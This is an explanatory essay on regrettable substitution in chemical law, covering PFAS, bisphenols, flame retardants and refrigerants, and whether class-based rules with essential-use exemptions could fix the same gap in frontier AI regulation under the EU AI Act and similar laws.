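# Regulating AI capabilities as a class rather than model by model

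## How chemicals and AI models are regulated one at a time

Most law on industrial chemicals, and much of the newer law on advanced AI, works item by item. Duties or limits attach to a particular substance or model after someone identifies and tests it. Chemical regulators have long seen that when a government restricts one substance, manufacturers often switch to a close relative that nobody has tested and that may be just as harmful. This is usually called regrettable substitution. It is unclear whether AI rules invite the same move, and whether two remedies from chemical law, restricting a whole class and exempting essential uses, would work for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at the time.

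PFOS is a chemical that repels both water and oil. It belongs to the PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a group of more than 10,000 very persistent fluorinated chemicals. 3M, the main producer of PFOS, announced in 2000 that it would stop making it, and in May 2009 the members of the Stockholm Convention, a global treaty on persistent pollutants, added PFOS to their list of controlled chemicals. One of its replacements was PFHxS, which has a chain of six carbon atoms instead of eight. The treaty's members did not list PFHxS until June 2022 (Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues, 2025, *The unintentional role of chemical regulation in regrettable substitution*). Mongabay's *Should potentially harmful chemicals be appraised by class* (2026) describes a similar pattern in North Atlantic pilot whales, where bans cut levels of the banned PFAS by more than 60% while levels of the replacements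 were still rising.

In *Regrettable for whom?*, Cordner, Allgeyer and colleagues (2025) write of "detrimental" rather than "regrettable" substitution, because "regrettable" suggests an unfortunate accident. The difference matters for AI too, because a rule with an accidental gap may need a different repair from a rule that companies deliberately work around.

### How chemical law identifies and checks a substance

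The European Union's main chemicals law is REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), which the European Parliament and Council adopted as *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006). It regulates chemicals substance by substance. The legal definition of a substance includes additives that keep it stable and impurities left over from manufacturing, but excludes any solvent that can be removed without changing the rest.

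The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) sets out the naming rules in *Identification and naming of substances under REACH and CLP* (2017). If one constituent makes up at least 80% of the weight, the substance takes that constituent's name. If several constituents each make up between 10% and 80%, the name lists them all. Some materials have too many constituents, or too variable a mix, for either rule to work. ECHA calls these UVCBs (substances of unknown or variable composition, complex reaction products or biological materials), and companies identify them by source material and manufacturing process. Any significant change in either would probably make a different substance.

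These boundaries determine whose safety data a company can use. Companies that register the same substance file jointly. A company that registers later may use the earlier studies only if it shows that its substance is the same, including its purity and impurities, and gets the earlier registrants' permission. A molecule two carbon atoms shorter is a different substance and needs its own registration.

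Regulators also separate hazard from risk. A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm, and risk is the likelihood that it will. EFSA's *Hazard vs. Risk*, a short explainer from the EU's food safety agency, describes a shark in the sea as a hazard and swimming with it as a risk. The European Environment Agency uses a fuller definition from the Royal Society, which combines the probability of the harmful event with the size of its consequences. A government can therefore lower a risk without changing the hazard, by keeping people away from the substance.

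REACH puts the initial burden of providing data on makers and importers, under a principle the regulation calls "no data, no market". They must provide more data for substances they make or import in larger amounts.

| Tonnes a year, per maker or importer | What REACH requires |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | No registration |
| 1 to 10 | A dossier with basic data on physical properties, toxicity and environmental effects |
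| 10 to 100 | More test data, and a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | The same, plus proposals for longer and costlier tests |
| 1,000 or more | The same, plus proposals for the fullest set of tests |

As written, the regulation counts tonnage separately for each substance, so a company that makes 0.9 tonnes a year of each of ten closely related substances does not have to register any of them. For testing, however, the regulation lets companies infer the hazard of one substance from tests of structurally similar ones, provided they meet conditions in an annex. Toxicologists call this method read-across.

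Registration also doesn't amount to approval. ECHA checks that the dossier is complete and that the company has paid the fee, then issues a number without first evaluating the substance scientifically. According to its guide *Registration* (2017), industry is responsible for safe use, and regulators make spot checks or work on especially problematic areas. Dosunmu and colleagues see this as one way regulation helps bad substitutes reach the market. They cite a count of at least 531 PFAS registered under REACH, including 177 with the full registration required to produce or import a tonne or more. The EU first restricted PFOS in 2006, then addressed related chemicals largely one by one until five countries proposed restricting PFAS as a group in 2023.

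American law started from a weaker position. When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, about 62,000 chemicals already in use were added to the official inventory and presumed safe. Amendments in 2016 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to evaluate old chemicals as well as new ones, but the agency, unlike its European counterpart, still has the main responsibility for showing that a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024) cites an estimate that clearing the backlog would take 1,500 years even if the EPA met its statutory deadlines. The essay proposes dropping most of the elaborate risk assessment and regulating chemicals based on simple evidence of hazard.

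The EU is not close to a general overhaul of its system. On 27 April 2026 its environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, announced the suspension of the REACH reform begun in 2020, although the PFAS restriction could still go ahead, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026). Enforcement is also patchy. *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background note from the Council of the European Union, gives the results of 2,603 inspections in 29 countries. About a third of the substances inspectors found in imported mixtures lacked a required registration, and 16% of the restricted substances they checked did not comply with the rules. Some chemists argue that the rules focus mainly on single substances and deliberate mixtures and miss combinations that form by chance in the environment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory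 factor* (2026).

### How developers make, alter and test a frontier model

A frontier model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text (a token) in an enormous collection of writing and code. An algorithm compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. After trillions of tokens, the model has a broad range of abilities that nobody wrote into it by hand. Post-training then makes the model usable. Developers train it on examples of good answers. They also give it tasks whose results a person or a computer can judge, and further training strengthens whatever led to success.

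Developers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total computation, N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of tokens. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and for some years it tracked ability fairly well. It has tracked ability less well as developers have come to get more of their gains from post-training and from computation when the model is used.

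Developers can also make new models from a finished one. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, often at a tiny fraction of the original cost. In distillation, a developer trains a second, usually smaller model to imitate the first one's outputs. Compression stores each weight with fewer digits, or drops weights that matter little, so the model can run on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them.

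An operator can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. One way is to allow more computation when the model is used, so that it can reason for longer or make many attempts from which the operator keeps the best. Another is to connect it to tools such as a web browser or a command line and run it in a loop, so that it can carry out long tasks as an agent. The comparison with chemicals is weaker here, because the same weights can be far more capable with tools and extra computation than without them, while a gram of PFOS is equally toxic whoever holds it.

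An AI model is closest to a UVCB, ECHA's category for substances of unknown or variable composition. Nobody can yet reliably determine a model's abilities from its weights, so the practical way to identify it is by the data and process that produced it. AI law then needs an equivalent of ECHA's test for a significant change, to determine when a fine-tuned or distilled model counts as new.

Developers and outside testers run capability evaluations to find out what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as cyberattack or biological weapons. They choose an ability that would matter, such as breaking into a defended network without human help, and build tasks that require it. They then give the model tools and a limited number of attempts, and score the results, often against human experts. The developer or regulator can compare the score with a capability threshold, a stated level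 of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards or limits apply. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, since better instructions, more attempts or some extra training might have brought it out.

In the terms of chemical regulation, a model's dangerous ability is the hazard, and the risk also depends on who can use the model and what safeguards are in place. One safeguard is the model's refusal of harmful requests, which fine-tuning can remove while leaving the ability intact.

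Law-makers have several names for the models that call for such tests. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists "dual-use foundation models", from a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked, and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", from the EU's AI Act. Researchers mostly prefer "frontier", the term used in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and influential proposal by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023). A model typically enters these categories because of facts about itself, chiefly the computation used to train it, and the duties then attach to that model, even though the names sound like classes. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give the example of a rule requiring developers to evaluate frontier systems for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Such a rule can cover every model above a threshold, much as REACH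 covers every substance over a tonne, but it is still a per-model rule because each model is assessed separately. A class rule would cover every member of a defined group, including members that nobody has yet made or tested.

### The argument for class rules

The case for moving from per-model rules to class rules has five premises:

1. A rule tied to a named item leaves close variants outside it, or under lighter checks.
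2. Makers can produce such variants cheaply and have reason to.
3. The variant keeps the hazard.
4. Law-makers can define a class that catches the variants without catching too much.
5. Exemptions can preserve the uses that society needs.

Therefore, rules for frontier AI should restrict classes and exempt essential uses.

At least one government has accepted much of this for chemicals. The Government of Canada's *Risk management approach for per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), excluding fluoropolymers* gives a lower chance of regrettable substitution as one reason for addressing PFAS as a class. The government also limited the class by excluding fluoropolymers.

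For AI, each premise could fail. Companies release new variants all the time because customers want cheaper and better models, so a stream of variants does not prove that anyone is avoiding a rule. But the argument does not strictly require avoidance, since a dangerous variant that escapes testing is dangerous whatever its maker intended. It depends more on whether the danger carries over to the variant. A compressed or distilled model may lose the ability that made the original worrying, in which case the gap in the rule does little harm. However, regrettable substitution also covers replacements whose harms are unknown, which includes any untested variant.

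Regulating AI capabilities as a class could fail even if regulating models one at a time is inadequate. Chemists can define PFAS by their carbon-fluorine bonds, but it is not obvious what feature could define a class of AI capabilities. Exemptions are also awkward because attackers and the engineers who fix software flaws use the same skill to find them.

The argument for class rules also has an unstated step, because a legislature could instead keep per-model rules and extend the tests to variants. That looks hopeless for chemicals, given the backlog and the years a long-term toxicity study can take. But many AI evaluations take days or weeks, so advocates of class rules have to show that testing each variant would still be too slow, too expensive or too unreliable.

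### Earlier comparisons of AI with toxic chemicals

In 2019 the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain compared AI to asbestos at a conference on precision medicine. *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) reports Zittrain as saying that AI turns up everywhere without anyone having decided to install it, and may have "latent bad effects" that people discover too late to remove. A later notice from the Berkman Klein Center (2020) explains that the worry was about AI in health care done badly, and gives the example of image software that mistook a slightly altered picture of a cat for guacamole. Zittrain's comparison was about hidden spread and late discovery, and did not address substitutes for asbestos.

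*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Elicitation, cites Zittrain and takes the comparison much further. It begins with DuPont, whose toxicologists saw signs around 1961 that low doses of PFAS enlarged rats' livers. The company then suppressed the evidence. Most of the essay is about the American regulation that followed. By the early 1980s, federal agencies were producing very different risk estimates from the same studies because they started from different assumptions about low doses. In response, a 1983 National Research Council report, the "Red Book", separated risk assessment (how large is the harm, and how sure are we?) from risk management (what should we do about it?).

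The essay's author wants public-interest researchers to invest in methods of measurement, since AI companies will otherwise set the default assumptions. The author also wants attention to harms that build up slowly, and warns that experts who dismiss public anger lose the public's trust. These lessons don't directly address whether to regulate models singly or by class. The most relevant passage is on the limits of the analogy between chemicals and AI. The author writes that the set of chemicals is reasonably finite, while AI models keep multiplying and "minor tweaks can meaningfully change the safety profiles of those models". If small changes matter that much, a test of the original model is a poor guide to a variant, which is an argument against lighter checks for variants. But it is also harder to assume that the members of a class share a hazard in the way that PFAS share their persistence.

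Nobody seems to have argued in print for class rules on AI from the record of regrettable substitution. In the nearest proposal, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Under such a rule, a developer could not shed its duties by releasing a variant of its model, but the rule would do less about variants made by others. A similar problem arose with PFOS. After 3M stopped producing it, Dosunmu and colleagues write, other producers stepped in to meet the demand.

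## How banned chemicals were replaced by near-identical ones

Writers on chemical policy use "regrettable substitution" in two slightly different ways. Vandenberg, Rayasam and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing systemic problems with exposure assessments to protect the public's health*, use the term for replacements found to be hazardous. *Project TENDR*, a consensus statement on chemicals that may harm brain development, also counts replacements that are "virtually untested". The wider meaning is more useful to regulators, who have to decide before the test results are in, but it includes some replacements that will turn out to be fine. Both meanings apply whether governments banned the original chemical or companies gave it up under pressure.

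In a successful substitution the replacement does the same job and does less harm. The EPA was aiming for this in May 2012, when it published eight alternatives to nonylphenol ethoxylates, a group of cleaning agents that harm aquatic life. The programme behind the list had no budget for new tests, however, and relied on published data, manufacturers' data and computer models, according to Brown (2012), in *Why is it So Difficult to Choose Safer Alternatives for Hazardous Chemicals?*

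A company deliberately evades a rule when it picks or designs a variant because the rule does not cover it. *Four Chemical Trends Will Shape the Next Decade's Directions* describes how chemists can engineer molecules that perform as well as restricted PFAS, or better, and that regulators neither restrict nor monitor. In ordinary innovation, a company develops a variant because customers want something cheaper or better, whether or not a rule exists. A company may have both motives, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which mattered more.

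### Bisphenol A and the "BPA-free" label

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used in hard, clear plastics and in the resins that line food cans, and it develops the print on till receipts. It also acts like the hormone oestrogen. Canada banned it from baby bottles in 2010 and the EU in 2011, and American regulators withdrew approval for that use in 2012, after manufacturers had abandoned it. Consumers had begun looking for products labelled "BPA-free". GAO's *Substitution of Hazardous Chemicals* (2024), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, notes that manufacturers can print this label without regulatory approval.

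Many of those products contained bisphenol S (BPS) or bisphenol F (BPF) instead. All three molecules have two phenol rings (six carbon atoms with an oxygen and a hydrogen attached) and differ in the short bridge between them. The bridge is a carbon atom with two small carbon groups in BPA, a carbon atom with only hydrogen attached in BPF, and a sulphur atom with two oxygens in BPS.

Laboratory studies gave early warnings about both substitutes. Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, list one from 1998 in which BPF acted like oestrogen, and another from 2000 that found the same for BPF and BPS. But few studies had tested them on live animals, and nobody had studied how the body breaks down BPS.

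Rochester and Bolden searched the literature up to June 2014 and found 32 relevant studies out of 1,370, only seven of which involved live animals. For experiments that tested a substitute alongside BPA, they divided the substitute's potency by BPA's, so a score of 1 means equal strength. For oestrogen-like activity, BPF averaged 1.07 (range 0.10 to 4.83) and BPS averaged 0.32 (range 0.01 to 0.90). In one set of cell tests, both substitutes also raised levels of progesterone and a related hormone, while BPA did not. BPS affected zebrafish at concentrations as low as 0.5 micrograms per litre of water, in an experiment that also recorded fewer eggs and more malformed embryos.

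Rochester and Bolden's review concludes that BPS and BPF are "as hormonally active as BPA". That is a fair summary of the averages for BPF but generous for BPS, whose potency was about a third of BPA's on average and a hundredth in some tests. They also say that nobody knows whether a chemical half as potent in a dish has half the effect in a body.

Later reviews report more mixed findings. *Bisphenol S in Food Causes Hormonal and Obesogenic Effects*, a 2020 review, concludes that BPS is probably worse than BPA for the reproductive system, but less likely to damage DNA or promote one type of breast cancer. A September 2026 review, *Replacement bisphenols, phthalates, and micro-/nanoplastic exposures in human reproductive endocrinology*, rejects both the assumption that all the substitutes are safer and the claim that they are all more hazardous. In human testis tissue, for example, the bisphenols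 changed hormone output by different amounts and in different directions.

Most people are now exposed to the substitutes as well as to BPA. *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* cites an American study that found BPA in 96% of urine samples, and the substitutes BPS in 89% and BPF in 67%.

GAO writes that after decades of study there is still no consensus on whether BPA is safe at the levels people encounter. If it is, replacing it was pointless. The case is good evidence that companies will switch to a closely related chemical before anyone has properly tested it, but weaker evidence that the switch left the public worse off.

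### PFOA and GenX

PFOA is a PFAS with a chain of eight carbon atoms. Companies used it mainly as a processing aid in making fluoropolymers such as Teflon. In 2006 the EPA persuaded eight manufacturers to join a voluntary programme to phase it out by the end of 2015, and afterwards declared the programme a success. Dosunmu and colleagues are more critical, because the agreement did not bind companies outside it and there was little safety data on the chemicals that the eight members switched to.

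DuPont introduced its own replacement, GenX, in 2009 as part of the phase-out, according to the National Law Review. GenX has six carbon atoms instead of eight, and an oxygen atom interrupts the chain. In theory, these changes make it less likely to build up in the body (*Convergent GenX biodegradation by genomically designed and functionally screened synthetic bacterial consortia*). This was its main attraction, although data on how the body absorbs and excretes GenX were limited (*GenX uptake by wheat and rice in flooded and non-flooded soils*).

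The EPA allowed the new chemical, GenX, under a 2009 consent order, a legally binding agreement that required the manufacturer to capture at least 99% of the GenX in air emissions and wastewater. This requirement suggests that the agency did not think GenX harmless. Chemours, the DuPont spin-off that took over the plant at Fayetteville, North Carolina, said it would collect all the wastewater and send it elsewhere for disposal. GenX was found downstream of the plant in 2015, and in 2016 concentrations reached 4,500 nanograms per litre at a drinking water intake 90 miles away. *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)*, a review of the American rules, reports that the contamination affected more than 200,000 residents. In June 2017 local health departments asked the state for guidance on what to tell people (Pritchett, Rinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted Biomonitoring for GenX and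 Other Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances*).

The contamination also had a cause other than substitution. *Changing the structure of PFOA and PFOS* dates the plant's contamination of the river to 1980, long before DuPont sold GenX as a replacement. Chemours said in 2017 that a different production line had been releasing the same compound as a by-product. The EPA's 2009 order failed partly because it covered the compound as a product but not as a by-product.

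Whether GenX is worse than PFOA depends on the year of the comparison. The EPA expresses toxicity as a reference dose, the amount a person can take in every day for a lifetime without appreciable harm. It starts from a dose at which animals showed little or no effect, converts this to a human equivalent, and divides by a factor for uncertainty:

reference dose = human-equivalent dose ÷ uncertainty factor

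Regulators divide by a larger uncertainty factor when tests are missing. In its 2018 draft on GenX, the EPA divided by 300 and got a dose of about 80 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day. In the final version of October 2021, it divided 0.01 milligrams by 3,000 and got about 3 nanograms. The figure for PFOA at the time was 20 nanograms, so newspapers and campaigners could report that the substitute was more dangerous than the original (Food Packaging Forum's *US EPA publishes final toxicity assessment for GenX chemicals* gives all three doses).

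Much of that drop came from missing data rather than new signs of harm. The EPA itself gave data gaps as the main reason, according to the Environmental Working Group (2021), a campaign group that had lobbied for a stricter value. The EPA still defended the assessment when it received a formal request to correct it, replying that two outside peer reviews had checked the work and that federal toxicologists had independently re-examined liver slides from two key animal studies (EPA, 2022).

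The comparison has since reversed. In a 2021 client note, *PFAS Strategic Roadmap*, the law firm Sidley warned that the EPA was re-evaluating PFOA and might lower its dose. In 2024 the EPA set it at 0.03 nanograms, a hundredth of the GenX figure. That year it also set drinking water limits of 4 nanograms per litre for PFOA and 10 for GenX, the latter reported in *Residential Garden Produce Harvested Near a Fluorochemical Manufacturer in North Carolina*. The 2016 peak at the intake had been 450 times the GenX limit. In May 2025 the EPA announced plans to withdraw the GenX limit and keep the one for PFOA.

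There is some evidence that the redesign worked as the chemists had hoped. In 2017 and 2018, researchers took blood from 289 adults and 55 children in Wilmington, which draws its water from the river. *Changing the structure of PFOA and PFOS* reports that they could not detect GenX in any of it. GenX evidently does not linger in blood as PFOA does, but it does persist in the environment, so once it is in a river, people go on drinking it. Dosunmu and colleagues similarly conclude that PFAS replacements in general tend to be less toxic and to build up less in the body, but are about as persistent and mobile as the originals. The replacements often work less well too, so manufacturers have to use more.

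### Flame retardants in furniture

In 1975 California began requiring the foam in upholstered furniture to withstand a small flame for 12 seconds. Many manufacturers applied the standard to everything they sold in the United States, and they usually met it by adding polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs). Each PBDE molecule has two carbon rings joined by an oxygen atom and carries several bromine atoms, which interfere with burning. By 2003 it was clear that PBDEs persisted and accumulated in animals and people, and studies had begun to link them to hormonal and developmental problems. Americans had up to ten times as much PBDE in their bodies as Europeans.

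The EU banned pentaBDE, the flame-retardant mixture most used in foam, and its only American manufacturer, Great Lakes Chemical, stopped making it by the end of 2004. The company had announced a replacement, Firemaster 550, in 2003. Two of the replacement's main ingredients, TBB and TBPH, also contain bromine, but it is attached to one carbon ring rather than two, so they are less similar to pentaBDE than BPS is to BPA. TBPH has the same carbon skeleton as DEHP, a plasticiser known to harm reproduction.

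An EPA news release had suggested that Firemaster 550 was environmentally friendly and would not build up in living things (discussed by Vandenberg and colleagues). In 2005 the agency published a fuller comparison of flame retardants, which rated the health hazards of the mixture's ingredients as low or moderate and their persistence as low. Brown found that the supporting documents for two of the ingredients contained no data on cancer, long-term toxicity, reproduction or development. The ratings relied on expert judgement. The EPA had also estimated that the ingredients would break down into highly persistent substances.

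Researchers later found TBB and TBPH in house dust, in sewage sludge on both American coasts, in marine mammals near Hong Kong and in the Arctic. By one estimate, concentrations were doubling every one to two years. Chemtura, which Great Lakes had become part of, found that the chemicals harmed development in rodents, but argued that they posed no risk because they stayed in the foam. Its evidence was an experiment in which technicians laid filters soaked in salt water on cotton-covered blocks of foam for eight days and found no chemical in the filters. Vandenberg and colleagues call this test inappropriate because people sit on furniture, which squeezes the foam and drives chemicals into the air and dust.

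Independent animal studies followed. One of them, *Sex Specific Placental Accumulation and Behavioral Effects of Developmental Firemaster 550 Exposure*, found sex-specific placental accumulation and behavioral effects in rats. *Urinary Tetrabromobenzoic Acid (TBBA) as a Biomarker of Exposure* reported that Firemaster 550 by then appeared to be the second most common flame retardant mixture in foam. In July 2026, 23 years after the launch, European food safety scientists were still updating their assessment of TBB and similar compounds (*Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants*).

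Other manufacturers turned to phosphorus-based flame retardants. *Flame retardant exposure assessment* reports that use of these has grown since 2005, and one of them is chlorinated tris, which manufacturers removed from children's pyjamas in the 1970s. Regrettable substitutes can therefore include old chemicals with known problems as well as new ones with no data.

California eventually removed the need for a substitute by revising its flammability standard. From January 2014 (*Identifying Chemical Groups for Biomonitoring*), furniture makers could comply without adding any flame retardant. For decades, one part of the state government had been creating demand for chemicals that another part was trying to control. As long as the flame test stayed in place, a ban on pentaBDE was bound to lead manufacturers to look for a similar chemical.

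### Refrigerants, the hard case

Engineers developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s as safer replacements for refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which were variously toxic, corrosive or flammable. CFCs are none of these, but they are so stable that they survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described this process in 1974, and in 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol to phase CFCs out.

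Industry then relied on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) as a stopgap. These contain some hydrogen, which lets reactive molecules in the lower atmosphere break down most of the gas before it reaches the ozone layer. Industry next moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. The figures below, for one common refrigerant of each kind, come from the protocol's annexes.

| Refrigerant | Chlorine | Ozone damage per kilogram (CFC-11 = 1) | Warming per kilogram over 100 years (carbon dioxide = 1) |
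|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | Yes | 1 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | Yes | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFC-134a | No | 0 | 1,430 |

GAO lists this as an example of the risks of substitution, because some substitutes proved to be potent greenhouse gases. On these figures, though, each step also reduced the warming per kilogram of gas. A world that had kept CFCs would have had a thinner ozone layer and a warmer climate. HFCs were still a growing climate problem as demand for cooling rose, and in 2016 the parties to the protocol agreed to phase them down as well.

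Replacing CFCs does not seem to be a regrettable substitution in the same sense as the others, because the replacement was clearly better for ozone, the reason for the change, and no worse for the climate. The climate hazard was no surprise, since the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan had calculated in 1975 that CFCs trap heat. But governments had written a treaty about ozone, and they judged the substitutes mainly by their effect on it. A stricter test would have considered the climate from the start, though it might have delayed the end of CFCs.

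### What made the swaps likely

In the cases that went badly, the useful property and the hazard had a common cause, so replacements that kept one tended to keep the other. *Development of an oral reference dose for the perfluorinated compound GenX* notes that the physical properties that make PFAS commercially useful also stop them breaking down. Any PFAS that repels water and oil and survives heat will therefore probably persist. Similarly, the two phenol rings in bisphenols let them link into plastics and also help them fit the body's oestrogen receptors. Joel Tickner, a professor of environmental health, told Brown that companies often choose a new compound because it resembles the old one and so should keep its good qualities.

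Refrigerants containing chlorine and fluorine both damaged ozone and trapped heat. Chlorine caused the ozone damage, and chemists could make a good refrigerant without it. Heat-trapping was harder to remove because it comes from the carbon-fluorine bonds that also make the gas stable. The corresponding question for AI is whether a developer can remove a dangerous ability and keep the useful one.

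It also mattered that the pressure fell on a named substance, even when it did not come from law. The PFOA phase-out was a voluntary agreement and "BPA-free" was a marketing claim, but a company could fully satisfy either by using a closely related chemical, just as it could with a ban on one chemical. In AI, a voluntary commitment about one named model could have the same gap as a statute about one.

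Finally, the substitutes needed little testing before sale. The EPA told Brown that manufacturers had run toxicity tests on fewer than half the new chemicals they proposed to sell. *Changing the structure of PFOA and PFOS* puts GenX in Europe at an estimated 10 to 100 tonnes a year, below the level at which REACH starts to require proposals for the longer and more expensive studies. Dosunmu and colleagues point out that such studies are very expensive relative to the small quantities in which a new alternative first sells. A bad result also means finding and testing another alternative, so a company facing a deadline finds it easier to put off dealing with the danger of a bad substitute.

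GAO warns that removing a hazardous chemical quickly can lead companies to adopt substitutes whose risks are largely unknown, and asks how governments should balance urgency against the time needed for an informed choice. People remain exposed to the original chemical while testing goes on, but faster bans without faster testing could speed up the cycle of replacing one hazardous chemical with another.

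These cases don't show how often substitution fails. They are famous because they went wrong, and a replacement that caused no trouble would attract few studies. The conditions above explain why a bad replacement is likely when they hold, but they don't show that most replacements are bad.

### Five years for each restriction

The best recent evidence that the pattern extends beyond a few cases is the European Court of Auditors' *The EU approach to PFAS ("forever chemicals")*, an audit published on 18 November 2026 and covering January 2020 to March 2026. The auditors found that restricting a single PFAS in the EU takes five years on average and often leads to its replacement by another PFAS already on the market.

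At the press conference, Joëlle Elvinger, the member of the court in charge of the audit, said that assessing the hazard takes six years on average before the restriction procedure starts (reported in Klatt (2026), *PFAS*). With the five years for the procedure itself, one substance takes about eleven years, and companies make and use some 1,400 substances in the same family. A manufacturer that tracks the procedure has plenty of time to prepare a successor. The regulator then starts again with a chemical that may have less data behind it than the last one.

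The auditors also found that EU law has not produced enough information to assess the hazards of most PFAS, and that the principle of "no data, no market" has remained largely theoretical for these chemicals. Elvinger attributed this partly to REACH's tonnage bands, which require the fullest tests only for substances above 1,000 tonnes a year. Hazard assessments are sometimes inconclusive. Enforcement is also limited, and a third of member states carried out no targeted checks on PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025.

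These findings support the first premise of the case for class rules, at least for PFAS. A restriction on one named chemical leaves its relatives on the market, and companies use them. The findings are weaker evidence for the third premise, that the relatives are as dangerous. The lack of data on the replacements is a reason to worry about them, but it also means no one knows how dangerous they are. Elvinger said only that the new PFAS may carry similar risks.

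### Who is to blame

Dosunmu and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of regulation, though they describe its role as unintentional. They describe an arms race in which regulators restrict a chemical after years of gathering evidence, industry innovates within the new limits, and regulators start gathering evidence again. The EPA even contributed to this cycle by working with manufacturers to move them from PFOA to alternatives with little or no hazard data.

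They do not excuse the companies. 3M confirmed in 1975 that PFOS matched a compound that outside researchers had found in human blood, and did not tell the public or regulators until PFAS were widespread. The EPA later fined DuPont $10.25 million for repeatedly failing to report information about the risks of PFOA. But they mainly propose a change of procedure. Before issuing a registration number, ECHA would run an automated "traffic light" check for signs that a substance causes cancer, damages genes or fertility, or persists and accumulates. A flagged substance would need a full evaluation before going on sale.

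Cordner and colleagues interviewed people involved in the GenX case and analysed lawsuits, newspaper articles, and regulatory and company documents. They conclude that the switch from PFOA to GenX was a "foreseeable product of structural factors": the pressure on companies to grow, gaps in the statutes, and regulators' reluctance to use their powers. They ask for whom the substitution was regrettable because they think this kind of outcome is not really a failure for the industry, which kept producing while the public bore the consequences.

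Both accounts describe loopholes in the law and companies that kept quiet, but they differ on whether better procedure would be enough. Requiring tests before sale should stop most bad substitutions if Dosunmu and colleagues are right. But if Cordner and colleagues are right, companies will also work to weaken the tests and regulators will hesitate to enforce them, so reform must also address transparency and corporate influence over science.

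Cordner and colleagues' word "foreseeable" fits the GenX record better than "evasion" does. DuPont switched to GenX openly, under an agreement with the EPA and an order that set conditions on the new chemical. In 2009 the EPA had enough doubts to require 99% capture of the chemical, but it still let production begin without some safety studies. It cited the lack of those studies in 2021, when it cut the safe dose to less than a twentieth of the figure in its earlier draft.

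## Which AI models the rules cover, and which changes escape them

The first premise of the case for class rules is that a rule tied to a named item leaves close variants uncovered or under lighter checks. That is true of much chemical law, but AI laws treat changed models in several ways, so the premise may hold for one law or kind of change but not another.

The three most important laws are the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which are in force, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three use the amount of computation in training (training compute) as an easily measured proxy for dangerous ability. The justification is a set of findings, called scaling laws, that a model's performance improves predictably with its training compute, data and number of parameters.

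Compute is a useful proxy for regulators only while it rises and falls with a model's abilities. The two have already diverged somewhat as development methods changed, and they can also diverge because companies try to stay below a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warned that such a threshold gives developers an incentive to keep models under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

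### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. The lower tier covers any model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. But a model that only transcribes speech isn't covered, no matter how much compute was used to train it. A model below the compute threshold is still covered if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

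The upper tier covers models "with systemic risk". A model belongs there if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, though the provider can try to rebut this. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses this threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

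The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Compute is therefore the usual way into the upper tier, but not the only one. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". That description fits the legal definition but is less accurate about the usual trigger, which is compute.

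The Commission gained the power to impose fines under these rules on 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed other parts of the Act in 2026 but left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable, as the National Law Review notes.

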